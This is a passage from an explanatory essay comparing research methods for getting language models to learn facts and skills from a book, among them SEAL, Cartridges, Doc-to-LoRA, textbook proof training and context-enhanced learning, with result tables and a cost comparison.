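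In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose its own ways of studying each document. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting text correctly answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times as many as after plain fine-tuning. On questions about financial reports, it scored 26%, up from about 10% with plain fine-tuning. The second score is still low, so varied rewriting seems much better at teaching isolated facts than at preparing a model for harder questions about long documents.

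### A model that learns to write its own notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train a model to write useful notes. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on what follows from it. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each set and tests that copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It then rewards the model for the notes that led to the best score.

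They tested Qwen2.5 7B on passages from SQuAD. The second column below is for 200 passages learned together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's ordinary notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

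Training on the passage alone again taught the small model almost nothing. After only two rounds of practice, the model's own notes were at least as useful to it as those of the much larger GPT-4.1. But even after training on the best notes, it got more than half of the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen SQuAD because the model could fully understand the passages when they were in its prompt.

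Learning to take notes is slow, because testing each set of notes means training and examining a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds, each with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage, require 500 tests, or roughly four to six hours if the system runs them one at a time. Forgetting is a more serious problem for a textbook. The model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones.

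SEAL also tests skill, using puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Here the model chose settings for its training, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples, instead of writing notes. The model, which has 1 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its prompt. After brief training, it succeeded in 20% of attempts with the settings it originally chose and in 72.5% once it had practised choosing them. Training clearly beat reading here, but the final test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that brief training could solve.

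### A trained cache instead of new weights

*Cartridges* describes a method between reading and training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small key-value cache, called a cartridge, which the model then uses as though it had produced the cache by reading the book.

To make one, they put a short stretch of the book in the prompt, between 512 and 4,096 tokens, and have the model ask and answer a question about it. Generic instructions call for different kinds of exchange, such as a summary, a practical use or a creative task. The system then adjusts the cartridge until the model without the text predicts the same words as the model with it. For each word position, the error is

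Σ P(word, with the text) × log [P(word, with the text) / P(word, with the cartridge)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words. The error is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. This objective, called context distillation, tells the model how likely every word should be, whereas ordinary training gives it only the one word that came next. On the Kalamang test, switching to it from ordinary training raised the score by 8.6 chrF points with the same generated conversations.

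In several tests with small Llama models, cartridges worked as well as putting the full text in the prompt, while using 38.6 times less memory and letting a chip produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. If the same saving held for the earlier example of a 400-page textbook and a fairly large model, the 87 GB cache would shrink to about 2.3 GB. Making a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model takes around half an hour on eight H100 chips, so the method suits a book that many people will ask about.

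A cartridge can also hold a book longer than the model's context window. The full Kalamang grammar was 484,000 tokens in the researchers' format, and the Llama model's context window held only about 130,000. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated up to 11 chrF points better than with the first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. It did about as well as with a version cut to 60,000 tokens after people had removed everything irrelevant to translation. Vocabulary explains most of a score on this test, so the cartridge may mainly have stored more words, but the model could use them to translate new sentences.

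### A second network that writes the weight change

Training for half an hour per book is too slow for a user who has just uploaded a document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training run with a second network that takes in a document and produces a change to the model's weights.

The change takes a compact form called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is

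W′ = W + αBA

where α is a scaling number and B and A are two narrow tables. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, they have 64,000 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the second network on a very large number of documents, each with questions and the answers the model gave when it could see the document. The network learned to produce weight changes that made the model give the same answers without seeing the document. Once trained, the network took less than a second to produce the changes for a new document. Ordinary context distillation on one document took from about a minute to more than ten, depending on the number of practice questions, and scored lower in these tests.

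On SQuAD, a model altered by Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. That figure includes some credit for answers the model could have guessed, but subtracting its score without the passage changes little. In one set of results, the model recalled 18.5% of the answer text with no help, 74.0% with Doc-to-LoRA and 88.6% with the passage, so Doc-to-LoRA recovered 79% of the gain from reading. On longer documents, with questions that combine several facts, it reached about 85% of the full-text score. It reached only 66% on a test that involves counting and arithmetic with details from a passage, where an approximate memory is less useful.

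To answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, the base model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory, while the altered model needed less than 50 MB. But the altered model only had to recall a single hidden number in that test, and its accuracy began to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens. A textbook is more than six times that length and contains far more to recall.

A newer system, *Internalizer* (2026), applies the idea to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters. With a document of up to 4,096 tokens stored in the weight change, the model predicts 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the change. This tests whether the model can recite a few pages, which plain fine-tuning can also teach. The developers have not yet tried the system on real tasks. According to *vSFT* (2026), other groups have adapted networks of this kind to store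 code repositories and skills for AI agents.

### Proofs from two thousand books

Nearly all of these tests use questions about facts in a text. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on competence. It uses 300 proof exercises from university mathematics textbooks to compare giving Qwen3-30B passages from the book each exercise came from with training the model on other books.

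| What the model had | Correct proofs |
|---|---|
| No book | 13.3% |
| Random passages from the same book | 14.0% |
| Passages from the exercise's chapter and those just before it | 14.7% |
| Related theorems and their proofs | 15.5% |
| The same, with missing steps of the proofs filled in | 17.4% |
| No book, after training on a general set of mathematics problems | 35.9% |
| No book, after training on proofs from other textbooks | 43.9% |

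Putting the best passages from the right book in context added 4 points, while training on other books added more than 30. Looking up a related theorem is apparently much less useful than having seen many proofs. The gain from filling in missing steps suggests that textbooks leave out reasoning that a weak model needs.

The advantage of training on textbooks is smaller than 30 points. The model had been pretrained but not then trained to answer questions, so the textbook training probably also taught it how to set out a solution. Training on the general set, which is not a collection of textbook proofs, produced almost three-quarters of the gain. The comparison is also between 364,631 proofs from about 2,000 books and a few passages from one book. It shows that a large amount of mathematical practice works better than having a book in context, but training on one book might work no better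 than reading it.

Fang and colleagues also found that, in all six subjects they tried, training on the material in textbook order worked better than training on it in shuffled or reversed order. This fits Byrnes's view that a student learns linear algebra gradually.

A model can create its own practice in programming because a computer can check the answers. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), researchers generated exercises in the programming language Lua, discarded most of them after automatic checks, and trained a model on the rest. Its success rate rose from 11% to 62.5% on new exercises of the same kind, and from zero to a few percent on a harder exam. Practice helped the model solve new problems, but the benefit shrank quickly as the problems became less like the exercises.

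### A phrasebook that gradually disappears

A student usually does exercises with the textbook open at first, then relies on it less and less. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way on an invented translation task.

A text goes through five translations, each with its own phrasebook. In each one, the characters shift one place to the left, the first moves to the end, and the phrasebook then replaces each pair with another pair. For example, "a b c d" first becomes "b c d a". If the phrasebook translates "b c" as "P Q" and "d a" as "R S", the result is "P Q R S". After five translations, each character depends on ten characters of the original, so it is very hard to work out the phrasebooks from finished translations alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learning methods,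 the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of translation stages.

The researchers first trained the model on many sets of phrasebooks, until it could use any set in its prompt. Then they chose a new set for it to learn. Each exercise came with the rules it required, but they trained the model only to translate, not to predict the rules. They removed a growing share of the rules at random, until none remained 60% of the way through training. The model had to write only the final translation, not the intermediate steps.

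With the disappearing phrasebook, the model needed about a tenth as many examples to learn the task as it did without one, according to the paper. Zhu and colleagues gave the figure as a twentieth in a summary for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference.

In one variation of the experiment, a model that always had every rule it needed during training did no better than guessing once the phrasebook was removed, because it had learned to depend on the book. Leaving out 20% of the rules throughout training was enough to prevent this. Incorrect phrasebooks did not help, and correct ones helped only if the model had first learned to use a phrasebook.

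The trained model could translate perfectly without the phrasebooks but could not recite them. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the first half of a rule and asked for the second, it was right less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A model trained on a book's raw text, by contrast, can often repeat a rule without being able to use it.

This is a promising way to combine a textbook with practice, but the task is much simpler than linear algebra. Every rule has the same form, and the model had already practised with other phrasebooks of that kind. The training sets contained between 10,000 and a million exercises, while a textbook may have a few hundred, so someone would have to write the rest and check the answers.

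### Costs and gains compared

The entries below come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | What it stores | Cost per book | Cost per question | Facts gained | Skills gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in the prompt | A large temporary cache | One reading | Use of the whole cache | Many, if the model finds them | Some, mostly from examples |
| Retrieval | The text and an index | Very low | A search and a few passages | Many | Few: 4 points on proofs |
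| Plain fine-tuning | New weights | A few passes over the text | Nothing extra | Very few | Little evidence |
| Synthetic continued pretraining | New weights | Text hundreds of times the book's length | Nothing extra | About as many as retrieval | Little evidence |
| SEAL | A small weight change | Notes and a short training run | Nothing extra | 14 points on SQuAD | Success on a few puzzles |
| Cartridges | A small trained cache | Half an hour on eight H100s | About 1/39 of the full cache | About as many as the full text | Some translation |
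| Doc-to-LoRA | A small weight change | Under a second | Almost nothing extra | About 80% of the gain from reading | Little evidence |
| Context-enhanced learning | New weights | Thousands of exercises | Nothing extra | Cannot recite the rules | One invented task, perfectly |

SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA also require a lot of training up front, for the note-taker in SEAL and the second network in Doc-to-LoRA. After that, the same system can handle many books.

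### Who would write the training material?

Most of the successful methods need a model that can already write competently about the book. GPT-4 wrote the text for EntiGraph, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote it for Han and colleagues' best results, where its text was much more useful than an 8-billion-parameter model's. This is fine for a company that wants to train a small model on its manuals, but it would spoil the linear algebra experiment. GPT-4 has already been trained on linear algebra and would add explanations from that training, so the filtered model would learn from GPT-4 as well as from the textbook.

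The filtered model could write its own notes, as the models in SEAL and *Cartridges* did, but those models were reading about familiar subjects. Its notes on a book it couldn't follow would be of little use.

It might be better to train on the book one chapter at a time. The model would read a chapter, write notes, try the exercises and train on whatever it got right before starting the next. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights would not rule this out, because the model would read each chapter with weights already updated on the earlier ones. When a reader cited Doc-to-LoRA as progress, Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they weren't what he meant by real continual learning, which can build each new way of thinking on the last. Training chapter by chapter would at least attempt that. Its most obvious weakness is the forgetting that Zweiger and colleagues observed, since a model that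 lost the early definitions would find later chapters harder to read.
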